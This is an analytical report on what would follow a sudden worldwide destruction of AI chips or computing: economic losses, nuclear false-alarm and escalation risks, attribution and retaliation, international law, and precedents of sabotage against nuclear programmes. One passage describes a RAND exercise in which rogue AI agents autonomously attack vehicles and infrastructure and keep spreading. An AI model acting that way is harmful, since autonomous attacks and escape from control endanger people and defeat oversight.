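Insurers cannot always rely on a war exclusion in court. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia. Its insurers argued that the attack was a warlike act and therefore excluded. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, and the two sides later settled. In 2022, Lloyd's had told its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from their specialist cyber policies. If nobody knew who had destroyed the chips,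 or whether a government was involved, owners might wait years to learn whether they were covered.

Shareholders would therefore bear most of the loss at first, including people whose pension funds own technology shares. Lenders would lose money if a borrower failed. Taxpayers might pay too, since a government could rescue a large lender or help domestic AI companies rebuild.

### Why a ban on rebuilding would cost more

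If nobody could ever replace the chips, companies would lose all their future profits from AI, and many loans would never be repaid. Half-built data centres and some specialised factories would have little other use. A permanent ban would also remove the hope of recovery that supports share prices after a temporary loss.

The larger cost would be lost growth, which would build up slowly. The IMF estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, according to fnnews (2026). After ten years at that rate, the world would be producing about 1 to 8 percent more. At today's level of output, a ban would then cost $1.2 trillion to $10 trillion in the tenth year alone. The OECD's estimate for productivity growth, 0.2 to 0.6 points a year, falls within the IMF's range.

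Some of this loss would be offset, because engineers, electricity and the money now going into data centres could be used for something else. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates, so a ban might make mortgages cheaper. But if AI improved much faster than these forecasts assume, which it could, the ban would cost far more. Some people want a ban because they fear such AI would be uncontrollable.

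### An announced, gradual shutdown

AI chips lose much of their value within a few years anyway. If computing power per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year, in three years a new chip will match today's for about 30 percent of the price. With three years' notice, owners could earn back most of what they paid for their existing chips, use that income to repay loans, and cancel orders for new chips. Customers could retrain staff and move work to other software. Governments could also compensate owners or guarantee some debts, which would make a panic among lenders less likely.

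Shareholders would be protected much less, because share prices depend on expected profits and could fall on the day of the announcement even though every chip was still running. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would soften the fall because it lets companies keep running existing models. Its 120 days for registering and moving chips would still be short for a company that had borrowed expecting years of continued growth.

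## How would nuclear forces read a sudden loss of computing?

If the world lost only its AI chips, nuclear-armed states could still see whether missiles were coming, so they would have little reason to think a nuclear attack had begun. A general computing loss would be more dangerous. A state's warning screens and its links to its own weapons could fail within minutes of each other, and an enemy planning a nuclear first strike might try to cause that. In past false alarms, officers held back because another instrument showed no sign of an attack. After a general loss, the other instruments might have failed too.

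### From sensor to order

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The United States relies on satellites and ground radars for warning. The satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch, which gives 25 to 30 minutes' notice of a missile from another continent, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The radars detect the missile once it rises above the horizon, which gives about 15 minutes' notice. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive sooner.

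Computers combine these reports and pass them to warning centres such as the headquarters of NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada. Officers there check whether the satellites and radars agree. If the threat still looks real, they confer with senior commanders and then with the president. In 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. An order to fire would go to missile crews, submarines and bombers by radio, satellite or cable.

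The president has so little time because of a policy of launch on warning, or launch under attack, which means firing missiles before the enemy's warheads can destroy them. A state that waits for the first explosions can be certain it is under attack, but it may lose many of its weapons. The United States made launch under attack part of its war plans in the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought this weakened an older safeguard of confirming that an attack was really happening. China has traditionally planned to retaliate after an attack, but Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, thought it was considering launch under attack, probably as a temporary measure during crises.

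The Soviet Union also prepared for the possibility that its leaders would be dead or out of reach. In the 1980s it developed a system called Perimeter, in which a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to missiles under certain conditions, reportedly including both a loss of contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions. A computing failure could cause the loss of contact but not the explosions, so it should not have been enough to permit a launch. Russia has not disclosed what has become of Perimeter since.

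Parts of the nuclear command and warning systems are separate from ordinary computing and built to survive a nuclear war. Commanders can work from underground centres or aircraft and have several kinds of link to their forces. But these systems are less separate than they used to be. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) explains that for most of the nuclear age, the United States relied on a few warning satellites that were rarely used for anything else. Today many sensors and the centres that process their data also support ordinary military operations. Acton adds that the United States cut back on spare equipment after the Cold War to save money.

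Nuclear messages also travel over fibre-optic cables, and governments keep secret how much of that route also carries civilian traffic. Since 2017 the United States has committed more than $77 billion to replacing old analogue command equipment with digital systems. The new equipment has more in common with the computers in banks and hospitals, so a single event is more likely to disable both.

Armed forces increasingly use AI to sort the data from these sensors, partly so that warning continues when some of them fail. If the world lost its AI chips, analysts might have more raw data than they could read. But the satellites and radars should still detect a launch, as they did before AI sorted their data.

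### What governments have threatened

Some states have warned that they might answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples include attacks on civilian infrastructure and on nuclear command and warning systems. President Obama's 2010 review had no such wording, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. In 2022 the Biden administration narrowed the wording, but it still wanted nuclear weapons to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", as quoted in Blaze Media's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*.

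The 2018 wording is probably the best guide to American policy in 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that he did not plan a formal new posture review and that the first Trump administration's declaratory policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. He is leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review". A general computing loss would easily count as a strategic attack under the 2018 wording if the president believed it was an attack. Losing AI chips alone might count too, since data centres are infrastructure, but a president seems unlikely to call it an extreme circumstance while hospitals and power grids still worked. Acton thinks the 2018 threat to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on command systems is disproportionate, and that enemies might dismiss it as bluster.

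Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons. One is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Another is an enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". A general loss of computing might disrupt those response actions, but the loss of commercial AI chips probably would not.

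Russia also lowered its threshold for answering conventional attacks with nuclear weapons. Under the 2020 doctrine, such an attack had to threaten "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Now it only has to create a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Russia does not explain whether a computer virus, or a machine that melts chips, would count as a conventional weapon.

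Russia has been more restrained than its doctrine might suggest. Ukrainian drones damaged one of its early-warning radars in May 2024, several nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025 and Yandex's data centres in October 2026. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after any of these attacks. But the attacks were all limited, and Russia could still detect and respond to a nuclear strike.

China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) reports that almost all Chinese analysts trust this pledge. Foreign officials and experts are more sceptical, and some doubt that China would keep it if a non-nuclear attack were destroying its nuclear forces. Even if China kept the pledge, it might move mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, and American officers could mistake that for preparation to fire.

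A worldwide loss of computing would also affect nuclear states that have few AI chips and little confidence that their weapons would survive an attack. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows it to strike first if it judges that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is coming. Schneider thinks such a country might strike first after only a small scare about its command system.

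### False alarms and lost contact

On 23 May 1967, one of the largest solar radio bursts on record caused strong interference at the three American radar sites that watched for ballistic missiles, in Alaska, Greenland and England. Officers took it for deliberate jamming, which commanders regarded as a potential act of war, and crews prepared nuclear bombers for take-off. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) describes the incident.

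The US Air Force had opened a solar forecasting centre less than two years earlier. Its forecasters used reports from observatories to convince commanders at NORAD that the Sun was the likely cause, and the bombers stayed on the ground. If they had taken off, commanders might have been unable to recall them, because the storm was also disrupting radio. Official records give few details, so Knipp and colleagues rely partly on the memories of people who were there. If their account is right, this is the closest precedent for a worldwide computing failure, because the storm blinded warning equipment in several countries at once, with no enemy involved.

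The best-known false alarms came from computers reporting missiles that did not exist, rather than from a loss of computing. On 9 November 1979 screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack had somehow fed into the live display, and engineers could not reproduce the fault. Robert Gates, later secretary of defence, wrote that a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems had seen no launches. By then ten fighters were in the air, as was the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

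In 1979 officers could ask the radar sites directly whether they had detected anything. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also credits low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, which made officers sceptical from the start. This may overstate how calm relations were, since the National Security Archive describes them as already difficult.

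Seven months later a chip costing 46 cents failed in a NORAD computer. The computer regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally zero. On 3 June 1980 it replaced some zeros with twos, so commanders saw reports of 2 and then 200 missiles coming from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. Once again the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. The error happened again three days later.

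Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, warned Carter that an unrelated fault could cause another false alert, but he trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident. He thinks officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if a real Soviet missile test had taken place at the same time, or if the two countries had been in a crisis.

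On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, mainly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radars later showed nothing. Petrov's reasoning might not help after a general computing loss, because an enemy preparing an all-out attack would want to disable as much as possible.

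On 23 October 2010 the US Air Force lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles in Wyoming for nearly 45 minutes. Crews received error messages and warnings that launch sites were down, and the air force hurriedly inspected the silos in case someone had broken in. Officials also told President Obama, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* reports that the cause appeared to be faulty equipment in one launch control centre, and that contact returned once crews had isolated that centre. The air force had seen a similar fault about ten years earlier, so officials had an innocent explanation to consider. Hundreds of other missiles were also working normally, and there was no sign of an attack.

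These cases are good evidence that officers look for other explanations before they recommend a nuclear strike. Schneider concludes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. But in each case the officers could check something else, such as a radar, an observatory or a silo they could drive to. The record is also biased, because few people would have survived to study a false alarm that started a nuclear war.

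### Systems with two jobs

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has argued that states could start a nuclear war by accident because their nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, which he and his co-authors call entanglement. A warning satellite, for example, may watch for nuclear missiles and also help to shoot down conventional ones. An enemy that attacked it to win a conventional battle would also weaken the other side's ability to detect a nuclear attack.

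Acton and colleagues describe three ways a sudden loss of computing could lead to nuclear use, two of which are "crisis instability" and "misinterpreted warning". In crisis instability, a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons and takes risks to protect them. Russia, for instance, might respond to the loss of its warning satellites by preparing missiles for launch at very short notice. In misinterpreted warning, a state wrongly takes an attack on equipment shared by its nuclear and conventional forces as preparation for a nuclear strike.

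The third danger, which they call the "damage-limitation window", could arise even if officials did not expect an immediate nuclear attack. American plans for nuclear war include destroying some of the enemy's weapons before it can fire them, which requires good sensors and communications. If those were failing, officials might feel they had to act soon or lose the chance. This pressure may ease, because Colby reportedly wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, though not necessarily to drop it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

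Acton and colleagues consider two nuclear powers already fighting a conventional war, each expecting the other to attack. Without a war, officials would have more reason to suspect an accident. But a general loss of computing could damage far more shared equipment than either side would attack in a conventional war.

One state's precautions could also alarm another. If Russia moved its missiles out of their bases after losing its computers, the United States might put bombers on alert, and Russia might take that as confirmation of its fears. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off such a "chain reaction". An official said he could not assure them that it wouldn't, and that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

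In a 2021 paper for the Atlantic Council, Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa question whether entanglement, and the confusion it could cause between nuclear and conventional systems, would push leaders into using nuclear weapons. The Chinese and Russian governments generally do not see accidental escalation as a serious risk either. Acton and colleagues reply that this confidence makes accidental escalation more likely, because leaders who dismiss the danger do little to prevent it and may assume that any ambiguous event is deliberate.

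### War games about vulnerable command systems

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a war game with 580 players in 115 teams to test how people react when a nuclear command system might fail. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed the region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

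The researchers randomly gave teams different information. Some were told that the enemy probably had a way to hack their command system and stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Some were told that they could do this to the enemy. Others were told both, or neither.

| What the team knew | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Nuclear use in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It could disable the enemy's system, and its own was safe | 41% | 21% |
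| Each side could disable the other's system | 38% | 11% |
| Only the enemy could disable the other side's system | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams that had the weakness but no hacking tool fired early, although many experts had expected vulnerable teams to fire before they lost the ability. Many players in that group thought the weakness had made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons, and some doubted that their weapons would work. Teams became more aggressive when they thought they could disable the enemy, and often combined the hack with conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. Players also trusted their own hacking tools more than they had reason to. In the second scenario, about 30 percent of the teams without such a tool included one in their plans anyway.

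This is mildly reassuring about a state that fears for its own command system. But after a worldwide loss of computing, a state whose forces still worked might believe that its rival was helpless and see a chance to disarm it. That belief could easily be wrong, since the rival's submarines at sea might still be able to fire.

Some vulnerable teams also responded by letting junior commanders or machines decide when to launch. One team ordered local commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on its command system, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded. If a real government had given such an order, a worldwide computing failure could start a nuclear war that no leader had chosen.

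The results are only a rough guide to how leaders would behave. Only about a sixth of the players had nuclear expertise, and the enemy never responded to their moves. The 21 percent who used nuclear weapons were probably about six teams, so a few different decisions would have changed the figure a lot. The players also knew who their enemy was, and the failure they feared had not yet happened. Nobody has run the same experiment with teams whose systems have already failed and who do not know why.

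### Would blindness look like an attack?

Nuclear forces could read a sudden loss of computing as the start of an attack. An attacker who wanted to destroy a country's nuclear weapons would benefit from first disabling its sensors and cutting off its leaders. Officials know this, and a sudden loss of sensors and communications would be one of the few warnings they could expect. They might doubt that an accident could disable so much at once, because computer failures usually affect one company or network, and they would have little time to find the cause.

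But a first strike also needs missiles. If the satellites and radars still worked, as they should after an AI-chip loss, they would show that nobody had launched any. Officials would see data centres failing around the world and probably hear within minutes that other countries had the same problem. They might suspect sabotage and raise the alert level, but they would have no evidence of a nuclear attack. An all-GPU loss would be more confusing, because warning centres could lose their displays even if the sensors kept working. Officers might have to phone the radar sites for reports, much as they did in 1979.

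A general computing loss might also disable the sensors that detect missile launches. Intercontinental missiles take about half an hour to arrive, so if an hour passed without an explosion, the failure was probably not the start of an immediate strike, though an enemy could in principle delay its missiles to exploit the confusion. Without working sensors, officials would also lack the "reliable data" of a launch that Russia's doctrine mentions. A cautious leader could wait, particularly one with submarines that could retaliate later. Waiting would be much harder for a leader who expected to lose every weapon in the first strike.

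Governments would be most reassured by knowing that every country had lost its computers, since an attacker would be unlikely to disable its own. But with telephones and the internet down, a government might need hours to learn what had happened abroad, and it might not believe a rival that claimed to have suffered too. If one country kept more of its computers because its equipment was older, others might suspect it of the attack.

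Nuclear war therefore seems unlikely after a peacetime loss of AI chips, and considerably more likely after a general loss of computing or during a crisis. Nobody has the evidence to estimate either probability credibly. Even a small chance would matter, because such a war could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people.

In 2026 the United States and China took some modest steps that could help. In September the US government announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The US government had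 separately promised in May to keep a human "in the loop" for the president's nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

Human control of nuclear weapons would make it less likely that a machine treated silence as an attack, but the people in control would still need to find out what had caused the silence. An incident channel could help if it let Washington and Beijing quickly tell each other that their own computers had failed. Its equipment would have to survive the failure, and each government would have to trust the other enough to believe the message.

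## Would hiding the strike or claiming it reduce retaliation?

Neither hiding nor admitting responsibility for destroying the world's AI chips would reliably prevent retaliation. If the attacker kept silent, governments would have no known culprit, and each might blame the country it already feared most. An attacker who came forward could explain the purpose of the strike, say which systems it had spared and deny that a war had begun, but the victims would then know whom to retaliate against.

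The American military calls an operation clandestine if it hides the preparations and the attack itself, and covert if it hides who is responsible, according to War on the Rocks. Nobody could hide the loss of the world's AI chips for long, so the attacker could only hope to conceal its identity. The risk of retaliation would therefore depend heavily on attribution, meaning how confidently others could identify the attacker.

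### How doubt about the attacker affects deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several potential attackers. At most one of them gets a chance to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal representing all the evidence about what happened. The signal can suggest an attack when there was none, miss a real one or point to the wrong culprit.

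The defender decides whom to punish, if anyone. If an accident can't explain the evidence, the probability that suspect *i* is guilty is

*pᵢqᵢ* / (*p₁q₁* + *p₂q₂* + … + *pₙqₙ*)

where *p* is how likely each suspect is to attack when it has the chance, and *q* is how likely its attack would be to produce this evidence. The defender retaliates if that probability is above 1 − *y*, where *y* is the benefit of retaliating, measured against the added cost of hitting an innocent party. If *y* is a quarter, the defender must be more than 75 percent sure.

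The main result is that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose one of two countries has carried out an attack, both were equally likely to do it, and the evidence fits both equally well. Each has a 50 percent chance of being guilty. If the first becomes three times as likely to attack, its chance of being guilty rises to 75 percent and the second's falls to 25 percent. The second country can then attack with less fear of punishment, because the defender will probably blame the first. American authorities say that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, which fits this pattern.

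Better evidence can make an attack more likely. In one of the model's examples, American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. When they later see an apparent North Korean attack without the snippet, they are more likely to think it is a false alarm. Such an attack is then more likely to go unpunished, and the chance that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third.

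Real investigators have seriously misidentified attackers. In 1998 the United States traced intrusions into its military networks to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The model is less useful for deterring someone who wants to stop dangerous AI. A group convinced that AI was about to kill everyone would value success far more than it feared punishment, and in the model such an attacker strikes no matter how likely retaliation is. The formula is more useful for predicting what the victims would do next. In Yudkowsky's example the machines keep destroying new chips, so a victim might strike whoever controls them in the hope of stopping the destruction. That raises the benefit of retaliation. If *y* rose from a quarter to a half, the victim would need to be only 50 percent sure.

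### Three suspects

Suppose a government has lost its AI chips and has three suspects: its main rival, a small hostile state and an AI company. Based on their past behaviour, it initially puts the chance of guilt at 60 percent for the rival, 30 percent for the small state and 10 percent for the company. All figures in this example are invented.

Investigators then find that the attack needed a technology very few people could have. The government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival has it, 2 percent for the small state and 60 percent for the company. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching chance gives 0.12, 0.006 and 0.06. Dividing each result by their total, 0.186, gives new probabilities of 65, 3 and 32 percent. The company's probability has more than tripled, although the only evidence against it is that it probably has the technology.

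Next the government learns whether the rival lost its chips too. It assumes that a guilty rival would have spared its own chips 95 percent of the time, and that either of the other suspects would have spared the rival's chips 10 percent of the time.

| Suspect | At first | After the finding about technology | If the rival kept its chips | If the rival lost its chips too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rival | 60% | 65% | 95% | 9% |
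| Small hostile state | 30% | 3% | under 1% | 8% |
| AI company | 10% | 32% | 5% | 83% |

A more distrustful government might suspect that the rival had sacrificed its own chips to look innocent. If it put the chance of a guilty rival doing so at 30 percent instead of 5, the last column would show 38 percent for the rival and 57 percent for the company. Two governments could therefore blame different parties based on the same evidence.

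Countries with few AI chips would also look as if the attacker had spared them. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so a worldwide loss would narrow its lead over almost every rival, which American officials might find suspicious.

*Honing Cyber Attribution* argues that investigators can estimate in advance which states are likely to be behind an attack by considering which have both the capacity and the incentive to launch it. A strike like Yudkowsky's would then be hard to hide, because it would need an AI far beyond any known today, and investigators would start with the few companies and governments closest to building one.

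### Why governments sometimes keep quiet

Even a government that identified the attacker might not say so. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American intelligence soon found out, and the CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war. Yet the United States kept the Soviet secret for decades. In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson calls this collusion, by which he mostly means unspoken cooperation between enemies.

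According to Carson, this was because both sides wanted to keep the war limited. If the American public had known, it might have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, Winter-Levy's (2019) review of the book, says that a state can also hide its part in a war to signal to its enemy that it wants to avoid an open confrontation. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), Carson's theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions he studied.

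The political scientist John Schuessler points out in the roundtable that these were limited wars, which the great powers could mostly tolerate losing. The loss of every AI chip would be much harder to play down. Voters would see share prices collapse and chatbots fail, and demand to know who was responsible. Private investigators also expose more secrets than they used to. Winter-Levy gives the example of Bellingcat, a group of researchers that apparently unmasked the Russian agents who tried to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England.

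*#SorryNotSorry*, by Brown and Fazal, finds that states accused of cyber operations typically neither confirm nor deny responsibility. This helps keep a crisis calm while leaving open the possibility that they did it, which can make them look capable. After a worldwide attack, the same habit could be dangerous, because an innocent government that refused to comment as usual would be harder to rule out.

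### Four years of doubt about Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022, explosions damaged the Nord Stream pipelines, built to carry Russian gas under the Baltic Sea to Germany. Several Western countries initially blamed Russia, while Russia accused American and British intelligence agencies, according to the Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). Investigators later focused on Ukraine. German prosecutors say the group behind the explosions acted for the Ukrainian authorities, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. President Zelenskyy denies that Ukraine was involved.

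The first trial opened in Hamburg in October 2026, more than four years after the explosions. The defendant is a former Ukrainian officer whom prosecutors accuse of leading the attack. His lawyers say no direct evidence links him to it. The hearings will run until June 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia, and the court has not set a date for a verdict.

No government openly used force in response to the explosions. Doubt about who was responsible probably helped, since Germany could go on supporting Ukraine while its police investigated. But the stakes were also low, because Russia had already stopped sending gas through one pipeline and the other had never opened, so the explosions left nobody without heating that week. A government that had just lost hundreds of billions of dollars of chips, and feared losing more, would be less willing to wait four years for the courts.

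### Blaming a state or an AI

The research organisation RAND has tested how American officials and analysts might react to a worldwide attack with no known culprit. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, each lasting about two hours, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. About a third of the 50 participants across the four runs were current or former government officials.

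In the first round, players learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They also heard reports of similar attacks around the world, but weren't told who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the strike an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

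Players in every run discussed possible culprits without identifying one, even though other countries had been hit too. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. Both findings suggest that a silent attacker could set innocent countries against each other. However, the exercises were discussions among Americans, with nobody playing the Chinese government, and they can't show how likely a real president would be to order a strike.

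Some responses made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Players also wished the United States had already set up a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.

### What the law requires before a state uses force

The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, judged by their scale and effects. Melting chips across a country would probably qualify because it would physically destroy property on a huge scale. It is less clear whether disabling them remotely without damaging them would qualify. The Stimson Center (2025), a think tank, has urged governments to publish what they would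 treat as an armed attack in cyberspace.

The victim must also show who attacked it. In 1987 and 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The court ruled in 2003 that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for either the missile or the mine. It called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A government that struck its main rival on the 65 percent probability in the example would have a weak legal case.

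*Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* explains that finding the computers used in an attack is often easier than establishing who is legally responsible. A state is legally responsible for the actions of its own agencies and of people acting on its instructions, according to a Brazilian statement collected by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. If an AI company acted alone, its home country would not automatically be responsible, but lawyers disagree about when a victim may still use force on that country's territory.

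Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, which rules out force used only as punishment. A victim would therefore struggle to justify a military response after the destruction had ended, but if machines were still destroying chips, it could argue that force was needed to stop them.

An attacker that admitted the strike might plead necessity, arguing that it broke the law to prevent something worse. The usual statement of the rule comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm the essential interests of other states. The plea can't excuse aggression. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked tanker in international waters, to burn the oil leaking from it. No country protested, and the Commission treats the bombing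 as an example of necessity.

Destroying the world's AI chips would be much harder to excuse. Experts disagree about how great and how close the danger from AI is, a treaty might reduce that danger, and the destruction would seriously harm many countries. Even if a court accepted the plea, the attacker might owe compensation. The rule applies only to states, so members of a private group would have to defend themselves under ordinary criminal law.

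### Would anyone believe a warning or a reassurance?

Prior notice has sometimes limited retaliation. In June 2025 Iran gave warning before it fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Nobody died. President Trump thanked Iran for the notice and did not strike back. But Iran was a known enemy making a limited attack, and it had an interest in ending the exchange.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) uses a model of bargaining between states to show that even "cheap talk", statements that do the speaker no direct harm, can change what rivals believe about each other's intentions. One reason is that a threatened state may respond by arming, finding allies or striking first, so making a threat is risky. By the same reasoning, governments might take advance warning of a worldwide chip attack seriously because it would give them time to prevent the attack. An attacker that wanted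 to succeed would therefore have little reason to warn them.

Reassurance would be easier to offer after the attack, but harder to believe. An enemy might also say that the strike was over, or that it was not aimed at any country, to delay a response. Other groups might falsely claim the attack. After a general computing loss, many governments might not receive the message.

Sparing military systems would be more convincing than words, because officials could check that their satellites, radars and links to their forces still worked. That would make warning crews less likely to mistake the failure for the start of a nuclear attack. But officials could not be sure that the attacker had spared those systems on purpose, or would continue to. Armed forces also use AI chips, some of them in commercial data centres. The attacker would have to either leave those chips alone, which would let governments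 use them to go on developing AI, or destroy them, which would make its claim to have spared the military false.

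## How have states responded to sabotage of strategic technology programmes?

As far as anyone knows, no state has attacked another to stop it from building dangerous AI. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, and most of the victims did not respond with military force. Iraq and Syria did not strike back when Israel bombed their reactors, and Iran answered years of sabotage mainly by enriching more uranium. Iran did fire missiles in June 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed it openly and killed about a thousand people. None of these three countries had nuclear weapons, but Russia, which does, used only conventional weapons after Ukraine damaged parts of its nuclear forces.

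| Attack | Damage | Did the attacker admit it? | Military response | What the victim's programme did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Loss of the reactor, 11 deaths | Yes | None at the time | Turned to a secret weapons effort |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Loss of the reactor | Not until 2018 | None | Never resumed |
| Stuxnet in Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | No | Cyberattacks on companies | Kept growing |
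| Iran's Natanz plant, 2021 | Unclear | No | No open attack | Enriched uranium to 60 percent |
| Iran, June 2025 | Most enrichment plants, about 1,000 deaths | Yes | Missiles at Israel and a US base | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| Iran, 2026 | More nuclear sites, thousands of deaths | Yes | Attacks across the region | No sign of repairs by October |
| Russian warning radar, 2024 | At least one radar | Not formally | None clearly linked to it | Other warning systems kept working |
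| Russian bombers, 2025 | About 10 aircraft, by US estimates | Yes | Heavy conventional attack | Bombers kept flying |

### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, publicly took responsibility.

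Iraq had few ways to respond to Israel's attack on its Osirak reactor. It shared no border with Israel, had no missiles that could reach it and was already at war with Iran, as Amos Yadlin explains in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel ten years later, during the Gulf War, but Yadlin thinks it would probably have done so even without the Osirak attack. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's main nuclear site in revenge, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping.

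Syria was in a better position to fight because it bordered Israel and had many missiles and chemical weapons. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help and had hidden from international inspectors. Israel did not claim the attack. Yadlin says this gave President Bashar al-Assad "room for denial" and spared him the need to respond. Syria bulldozed the remains, and few foreign leaders condemned the raid.

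Yadlin's explanation is plausible, and it resembles the unspoken cooperation that Carson found between enemies in limited wars. Yadlin is not neutral, though, since he flew in the 1981 raid and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007. Assad might also have held back because he expected to lose a war.

### Sabotage and war in Iran

Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to negotiating with Iran or backing an Israeli air strike. Some scholars see such operations as a "pressure release", because they let a government act without starting a war.

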